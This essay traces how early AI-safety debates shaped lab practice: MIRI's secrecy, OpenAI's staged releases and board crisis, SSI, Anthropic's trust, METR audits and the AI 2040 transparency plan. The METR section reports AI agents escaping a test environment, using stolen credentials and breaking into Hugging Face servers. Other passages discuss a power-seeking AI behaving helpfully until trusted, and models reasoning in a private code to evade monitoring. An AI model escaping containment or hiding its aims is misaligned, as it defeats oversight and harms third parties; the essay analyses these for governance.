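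Openness was a doubtful way to compete with a company as large as Google. In February 2016 Sutskever still thought powerful ideas came from top people and that big clusters of computers mattered less. OpenAI says it realised in early 2017 that it would need billions of dollars. By July 2017 Sutskever was asking for an increase from 600 graphics processors to 5,000, and estimated that Google Brain had about 100,000. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member who had moved to Tesla, wrote to Musk in January 2018 that a laboratory that publishes but can't compete may be helping Google "for free", because Google can copy any advance and run it on a larger scale.

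Brockman had already told Musk in July 2017 that OpenAI should remain a nonprofit until the end of the year, add a for-profit company in 2018 that would also build hardware, and eventually become a government project. He put two question marks in place of a date for the last step.

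## How do AI labs now handle secrecy, oversight and founder power?

The institute at the centre of the early debate didn't make secrecy its general rule until 2018, eighteen years after its founding. By then OpenAI had also announced it expected to publish less. Some of today's practices are linked to the early debate by documents or by people who were involved in both. Others only resemble an old proposal, and the labs often had a closer model to copy, such as computer security or company law.

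### MIRI stops publishing

In November 2018 Soares, then running MIRI, announced that its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Staff would keep most results internal unless they explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected releasing them to make AI safer.

Soares (2018), in *2018 update our new research directions*, explained that he couldn't tell in advance where a theory would lead. MIRI's theory of safe AI might turn out like interval arithmetic, in which a computer keeps track of rounding errors by replacing each number with a lower and an upper limit. That makes no calculation faster, and if MIRI's theory were similar, everyone should have it. But the theory might instead be like probability theory, which can't recognise a photograph of a cat by itself, though researchers relied on it to invent programs that can. A theory of that kind might help somebody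 build a dangerous AI years later, in a way its authors hadn't foreseen.

Dai had said much the same about decision theory in 2012, and Muehlhauser had replied that he and Yudkowsky agreed. Soares didn't cite that exchange, but the same organisation was acting on the same argument, and Yudkowsky was one of the three people whose ideas had started the new research. No other lab's policy has such a clear connection to the early debate.

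Soares also had a newer reason. MIRI's researchers had noticed themselves avoiding ideas whose dangers they hadn't yet thought through. At MIRI retreats where everyone agreed to keep the discussion private, people reported that they could think more freely. This is believable, but it only shows that secrecy felt productive, since wrong ideas also come more easily when no stranger will read them.

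He expected that under the policy MIRI would find it harder to recruit, lose comments from researchers elsewhere and give donors less to judge it by. He wrote that these drawbacks had kept MIRI from closing most of its research years earlier. It could accept them now because it had more money and because, since the Puerto Rico conference, many other people had taken up the work of persuading AI researchers to care about safety.

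In Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018), Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, said MIRI's move to secrecy was useful, if only because it would produce data about the consequences. In December 2020 MIRI announced that the new research had largely failed, and that neither Soares nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as the main effort. The data on secrecy was poor because outsiders had seen very little of the work, so they couldn't tell whether the ideas were wrong or whether secrecy had kept away somebody who could have fixed them.

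In 2018 Soares had left persuasion to other groups, but in its 2024 strategy update MIRI turned to policy and outreach. One reader who welcomed the change wondered whether people recruited for their technical ability would be good at this work. An organisation that wants governments to stop the race to superintelligence has to explain itself to as many people as it can, so it has much less use for secrecy than one that hopes to solve the problem itself.

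### OpenAI's charter and staged releases

In its April 2018 charter, OpenAI still promised to share its work for the public good, but it expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future", as quoted by Axios. Sutskever had told Musk the same thing privately in January 2016, in an email reply about Alexander's essay. The emails show that the early debate had reached OpenAI's leaders, but not that the essay caused the policy.

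The charter also made a more unusual promise, that OpenAI would stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project shared OpenAI's values, cared about safety and came close to building AGI first. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race, a team that would be happy to see its rival succeed has no reason to cut its own precautions. The promise resembles that reasoning, but OpenAI didn't cite the model. Amodei, who worked at OpenAI, and Karnofsky, who had joined its board in 2017 when Open Philanthropy gave it $30 million, both knew the arguments. OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival qualifies, so it can avoid acting on the promise if it wishes.

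OpenAI made its first well-known attempt to hold something back in February 2019, with GPT-2, a language model that could continue a passage of text for several paragraphs. It published a paper about the model but released the weights of only a small version, less than a tenth of the full size, because it feared that people would use the full model to produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It released two larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

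Two graduate students at Brown University had already trained a copy of about the same size in August, working from the published description and using roughly $50,000 worth of computing. Krakovna had argued in 2016 that papers were safer to share than code because few people could rebuild a system from a paper. The GPT-2 copy showed that this protection can be brief when the method is simple and computing is cheap. The nine-month delay gave people time to study the smaller versions, but since nobody found much misuse of any version, we can't tell whether it prevented harm.

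OpenAI compared its decision on releasing GPT-2 with how biologists and computer security researchers handle dangerous results, so those fields are its documented precedents. Goertzel had also wanted people to learn from weak systems before strong ones arrived, but nothing links the release to him.

OpenAI still uses staged release, as it did with GPT-2 in 2019. In September 2026 it judged that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of ability in cybersecurity. It planned to release the model broadly but limit its strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). OpenAI had initially withheld the full GPT-2 model for fear of misuse, but with Astra it could sell the model and restrict only those abilities, as long as its safeguards worked. Commercial secrecy had also grown since GPT-2.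 When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the model's size, design and training data, citing both competition and safety. Outsiders can't easily tell how much each reason mattered.

### Secrets about codes

By the end of 2026, Anthropic had both published and withheld cryptography research. In July it described two attacks that its researchers had found with Claude Mythos Preview. One seriously weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme intended to resist quantum computers. The other was a new attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Anthropic explained in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) that it published both because neither affected any system in use.

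Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI later tested unreleased models and separately discovered weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026), the companies said they had promptly told the US government, restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They said they would not publish their methods or reveal exactly when they made the discoveries. They also said they were strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks.

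The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, and supported a faster move to newer standards without them. They planned to move their own systems in the first half of 2027, years ahead of their earlier schedule. They will have little reason to keep the findings secret once banks, governments and everyone else have replaced the old codes, because the findings will then do little harm. MIRI had no similar end point for its secrecy, because it didn't know what its theory might be used for or how anyone could defend against it.

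Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, thinks researchers should be careful about what they disclose but shouldn't slow down. Goldwasser (2026) argued in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* that people trust modern codes because strangers have spent decades trying to break them. She doubted that anyone could confine a mathematical discovery to one country or a handful of labs, so she thought a pause would mostly hold back the people who would report what they found. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a financial interest in the subject.

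Goldwasser accepts delaying the spread of a result but not its discovery. This distinction is useful because the early debate often didn't separate the two. Dai had feared both that his research would spread and that it would gather momentum. Her approach works well in cryptography, where an early warning lets defenders replace the broken code. It would work less well for a discovery that makes AI more powerful, since there may be nothing to replace.

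How far the US government went is in dispute. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) cites a *New York Times* report that the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the government, had asked both labs to pause this research. The agency wanted any further work confined to a small team that coordinated closely with it. Three days later, Reuters reported that Google had stopped too, and that the NSA was considering security clearances for people in the industry who do sensitive code-breaking. The agency might also demand a first look at important findings, according to *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking* (Faisal, 2026). The NSA disputed the reports that it had requested a pause, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI hadn't mentioned a pause in their joint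 statement.

Hibbard had expected the government to take over a successful AI project. The reports describe something milder that concerns only one kind of research. No one involved seems to have had Hibbard in mind, and the NSA had long tried to control cryptography. But the labs' experience supports his view that a government won't leave a private group alone with knowledge that affects national security.

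### A small lab with one product

Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) most closely resembles the closed team of the early debate. Sutskever founded it in June 2024, a month after leaving OpenAI, with the investor Daniel Gross and the researcher Daniel Levy. They announced that the company had "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence", and said they would hire a small team of the best engineers and researchers they could find.

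They defended this design by saying that a company with nothing to sell would have no product schedule to distract it, and that their business model would protect safety, security and progress from short-term commercial pressure. They intended to improve the machine's abilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead, but they didn't say how they would measure whether safety was ahead.

Investors put in $1 billion that September, when SSI had about ten employees, and a round in April 2025 valued it at $32 billion. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in March 2025 that SSI made visiting job candidates leave their phones in a container that blocks signals. Gross left that summer, and Sutskever became chief executive.

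Sutskever's view has since moved towards Goertzel's. In November 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that heading straight for superintelligence was still the default plan, but that he might change it. He said superintelligence might take a long time to build, and he now saw more value in releasing AI gradually, because people find it hard to imagine powerful AI until they can see it. SSI had by then raised about $3 billion and had no product on sale.

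Outsiders can verify SSI's funding, its founders' names and its lack of a product, but not that its safety is ahead of its capabilities, because they can't examine either. Its founding announcement names no board, auditor or other body that could stop a launch. When a lab sells a model, its customers can discover some of the model's faults. SSI's protection from the market means it lacks this check, one of the few that outsiders have on its competitors.

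SSI's plan resembles Yudkowsky's private team of 2000 very closely, and in 2018 Soares had already used SSI's phrase, "straight shot", for MIRI's research. Sutskever does not say in any document that he took the idea from either of them. He certainly knew the arguments by 2016, since he had answered one of them in writing. His years at OpenAI, which he left after a disagreement over who should run the company, may be enough to explain SSI's plan.

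### Who can overrule the builders?

That disagreement was the first serious test of a board's power over a leading AI lab. OpenAI's nonprofit board had controlled its business since 2019 and had a duty to humanity rather than to investors. On 17 November 2023, four of the board's six members, including Sutskever, dismissed Altman as chief executive. They said he had not been consistently candid with them, but gave no details in public.

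More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, then signed a letter threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board. A law firm that later reviewed the affair for the new board attributed it to a breakdown in trust and concluded that Altman's conduct had not required his removal.

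The OpenAI staff's threat to leave worked almost as Yudkowsky had imagined in 2000, but he had expected engineers to use such a threat to protect everyone else. The staff also had a lot of money at stake, because a sale of employees' shares was about to go ahead. A threat to leave constrains directors whatever the motives behind it, so it can defeat a board just as easily when the board is right.

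Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to dismiss Altman, connects the episode to the early debate. She had worked at Open Philanthropy and joined the board in 2021, the year Karnofsky left it, though this doesn't show that she acted on an argument from 2012. The directors could dismiss the chief executive, but they had not persuaded the staff or the investors, and without those groups the board would have had little left to control.

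OpenAI restructured in October 2025. It had planned to end its nonprofit's control of the business, but dropped the plan after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 per cent of a new public benefit corporation, a kind of company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose as well as profit. The foundation appoints and can remove the company's directors, and its safety committee can halt model releases. When the change took effect, nearly the same people sat on both boards, so the foundation's directors were mostly overseeing themselves.

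The restructuring also removed a limit on profit. Since 2019 OpenAI had capped its investors' returns, with a limit of 100 times their money for the earliest investors, and had promised any profit above the cap to the nonprofit. This was close to Bostrom's suggestion that an AI company give away any profit above some enormous sum. Since 2025 investors have held ordinary shares with no cap, and the foundation gets a larger stake only if the company's value grows more than tenfold over fifteen years.

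Anthropic tried to keep its overseers separate from its investors. In 2023 it described a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees would choose a growing share of the company's directors. The trustees now elect a majority of the board and may not directly hold Anthropic's stock, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (October 2026), an article about the company's filing to go public.

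The same filing gave the seven founders 50.1 per cent of the vote on almost everything except the directors whom the trust elects, through a single share held by a company they own together. Each founder has pledged to give away 80 per cent of their stock, which would not reduce that vote. Their control ends if fewer than three of them stay in the holding company for 90 days, so three founders could hold a majority of the votes long after all seven had given away most of their shares.

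This arrangement makes it easier for the founders to give up money, which may reduce the temptation to rush. But founders usually lose power as they part with their shares, and these founders won't. Sutskever and Brockman's 2017 objection to Musk's terms also applies to a group of seven, though any one of the seven can be outvoted by the others, which would not have been true of Musk.

The trust is the main counterweight to the founders, but it has not yet publicly overruled them. Its power has no end date, though Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough majority of stockholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. If the founders' special share counts in such a vote, they could block a change but not make one alone. OpenAI's board also appeared to have strong formal powers, but they proved weaker when it tried to use them.

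Anthropic is connected to the early debate through several people. Amodei, its chief executive, questioned Tallinn in 2011 and Yudkowsky in 2013. Christiano, who argued with Dai about whether people could stay in control of AI, was one of the trust's first five trustees until he left for a government post in 2024. But Anthropic explained the trust in terms of company law and the limits of ordinary shareholder control, and nobody has produced a document that traces the trust's design to the early debate.

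### The critic who joined a lab

Karnofsky now works at Anthropic too. In July 2025 he told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that he was not a neutral party, because he is married to Daniela Amodei, the company's president and co-founder. He added that a nonprofit gains much of its influence from being independent, and that because he couldn't offer independence anywhere he worked, he gave up less than most people would by joining a company.

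He rated humanity's handling of AI close to zero out of ten. But he said many developers did not believe in the risks or did not care about them, so he rejected the idea that every lab secretly wanted to slow down and was waiting for the others. If Anthropic dropped out, he said, these developers would be delighted to have one fewer competitor and would hire the people who still wanted to win. He expected progress to slow only slightly even if everyone who shared his views stayed away from AI companies.

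He hoped that a leading company could find precautions cheap enough for its competitors to adopt. His example was farm animal welfare, where campaigners funded by Open Philanthropy had won promises from many companies to buy only cage-free eggs. The promises were cheap to keep and far easier to get than a law. He thought AI could not become really safe without government rules, but that it would be a shame to ignore what companies could do in the meantime.

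Karnofsky's argument resembles one Legg made to Yudkowsky in 2008. Karnofsky's version is better because he explains what a careful team would do near the front of the race besides try to win. But it is still convenient for anyone who wants to stay in the race, as Shulman warned about Legg's argument. Wiblin mentions critics who say Anthropic encourages everyone to race by being a strong competitor, a complaint others had made about OpenAI. Karnofsky can estimate what would happen if Anthropic left, but nobody can test that estimate.

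He has also changed his view of how mistakes come to light. In 2012 he wanted people to experiment with a harmless tool and learn from its errors. By 2025 he thought the best strategy for a power-seeking AI might be to do nothing wrong and be as helpful as possible until people put it in charge. Experiments on such an AI would reveal no errors to learn from. This is one reason for outsiders to examine how a lab trains its models as well as how the models behave.

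### The dispute over METR

Outsiders began to get that kind of access in 2026, after a serious accident. In July OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment, used stolen credentials and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI asked METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. METR is one of the leading outside reviewers, and it has a personal link to the early debate because it grew out of a research centre that Christiano founded in 2021.

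About a month later OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said that they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. OpenAI didn't publish its specific reasons.

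The three gave a different account. Korbak, who had been METR's technical contact during the investigation, said OpenAI told him orally, not in writing, that it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Wang said the company accused her of looking at an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, and its IT staff had failed to remove it when she asked. Balesni believed the three had lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

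The dismissed safety team members denied in a joint letter that they had leaked concerns about whether people could still monitor the Astra model's reasoning. The press had reported those concerns on 1 September. They feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to end its work with METR or give auditors much less access. OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and it did not connect the dismissals with METR or the Hugging Face incident (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

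Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI hasn't shown its evidence and the three may know only part of the reason. Employees have a duty to protect some secrets, such as security details and customers' data, and a company can fairly dismiss people who don't. But the next employee who talks to an auditor doesn't know what they are allowed to share, so employees may withhold information the auditor needs, even if OpenAI never intended it.

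### What the auditors can see

On 12 September, before the dismissals, Altman had promised to give independent evaluators the same access as employees, in response to a similar promise from Anthropic. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside groups, including METR and Apollo Research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of groups but found that the agreements fell short of Altman's promise. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also described the pilot as much more restrictive. The three researchers had feared that METR would lose its place altogether, which did not happen, but their concern about its access had some basis.

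In October, Anthropic gave METR's researchers employee-level access to its internal systems (Abdullahi, 2026, *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*). This resembles the old LessWrong suggestion of letting trustworthy outsiders inspect an AGI's code on site. Neither organization appears to have got the idea there, and banks and power stations have long had on-site inspectors.

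A METR employee has described how much harder the work is without such access. For a report on the risk of losing control of AI, METR sent questions to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. It had to show in advance that each question was clearly connected to that risk, so it couldn't just ask a company to describe its training process in detail. Lawyers and press officers reviewed the answers, and the companies could remove anything from the published version. For months only a few people at METR could see everything. During one exercise inside a company, one METR employee spent three weeks hiding his progress from his manager.

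In Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice*, a friend of the employee compared this to checking a building's security by asking its owner, "Are you aware of any doors that might be unlocked?" Dai had worried about errors that nobody thinks to look for, and a reviewer who must justify every question beforehand would struggle to find them.

AI companies will soon face more review under a voluntary agreement and a state law. Six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have agreed with the White House to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). The government's minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the companies will choose their auditors before those standards are finished. Illinois has gone further with a law, signed in July 2026,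 that will require large developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. It is the first American state to do so, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

Hibbard wanted the law to make AI designers answer to the public, and an audit requirement is a small step in that direction. No document connects either measure to him. Foster had asked Yudkowsky whether his reviewers would be yes-men, and neither measure fully resolves that concern. A company that picks and pays its auditor can choose a more agreeable one the next year, which is a familiar problem with company accounts.

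### AI 2040 and research without secrets

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published a bold proposal for open development. *AI 2040* describes a scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow down, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The group calls the scenario a recommendation, not a prediction. The plan would also spread power among more companies and countries, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Rodriguez and Cox, who interviewed Kokotajlo, describe a cautious decade in which people work out how to make AI safe and keep the process reversible.

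The group prefers what it calls total research transparency. Companies would still own their data centres, but almost all their code, experiments and methods would be open to the public immediately. Anyone could buy computing time there and run experiments on the newest models. The model weights would stay locked inside the data centres, and nobody, including the companies' own researchers, could look at them directly.

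To protect the weights, the planners would limit all data leaving the research centres to about one megabyte a second. At that rate, a description of a new algorithm could get out almost immediately, but a terabyte of weights would take nearly twelve days, even if a thief could use the whole connection undetected. The plan would also publish a copy of all outgoing data online for anyone to inspect.

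*AI 2040 transparency plan* compares this with three more closed arrangements and gives rough guesses of how much algorithmic progress would leak under the first three.

| Arrangement | Who sees the new methods | Share that leaks | Older idea it resembles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Almost anyone | 67% | Hibbard's published designs |
| Filtered transparency | Researchers and auditors on a secure site; others may read edited reports | 47% | Chosen outsiders who study the code but can't copy it |
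| Algorithmic security | Researchers and auditors who can't leave or send messages out | 14% | A sealed, secret team |
| Shut it all down | Nobody, because large-scale AI research stops | None | MIRI's present position |

The planners compare the last arrangement with MIRI's proposal but don't mention the other resemblances. They admit they are not security experts, but if their guesses are roughly right, moving from total to filtered transparency would prevent only about three leaks in ten, because researchers go home at night and remember what they have seen. It would also stop the public from checking a company's argument that its AI is safe. To prevent most leaks, a project would have to keep its staff locked in, and then outsiders could hardly oversee it at all. Goertzel and Pitt made a cruder version of this argument in 2012, when they doubted that any elite could keep its secret.

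In Armstrong and colleagues' model, sharing research narrows the leader's advantage and makes everyone cut corners. With an enmity of 0.5, a gap of 0.02 between two teams would leave a 96 per cent chance of disaster. The AI 2040 planners reply that a company has little reason to race for a better algorithm if its rivals will see it the same day. Their example is models that reason in a private code instead of readable English. Many researchers think such models would be harder to monitor, but each company has a reason to develop them in case another does. If companies could see that nobody was developing them, they could all choose not to.

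This depends on the treaty. Companies could still compete by using more computers or doing fewer safety tests, and unless the two governments limited both, the model's warning would apply in full. Hibbard hoped that democratic governments would stay ahead of dangerous people who used published designs. AI 2040 instead relies on two rival governments to watch each other, and on locked weights to slow down anyone working in secret.

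The planners see other drawbacks. A company might avoid looking for bad behaviour in its models if it had to publish whatever it found. The leading companies and much of the US government would probably oppose the plan because it would give valuable secrets to competitors and to China. The METR employee liked the idea for much the same reasons as the planners, but expected that people would have to settle for a more limited plan based on outside auditors.

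More modest cooperation is already under way. *AISN 54 OpenAI updates restructure plan* describes a 2025 agreement among researchers who had met in Singapore, which lists safety research that even competing companies and countries would benefit from doing together. Nobody has to give up commercial secrets under the agreement, which makes it easier to accept but much less useful as a check on any one lab.

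A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement asked why the American government in the story leaves the AI companies in private hands. The reader thought politicians would take the companies over if they came to believe that superintelligence was near and as dangerous as the project says.
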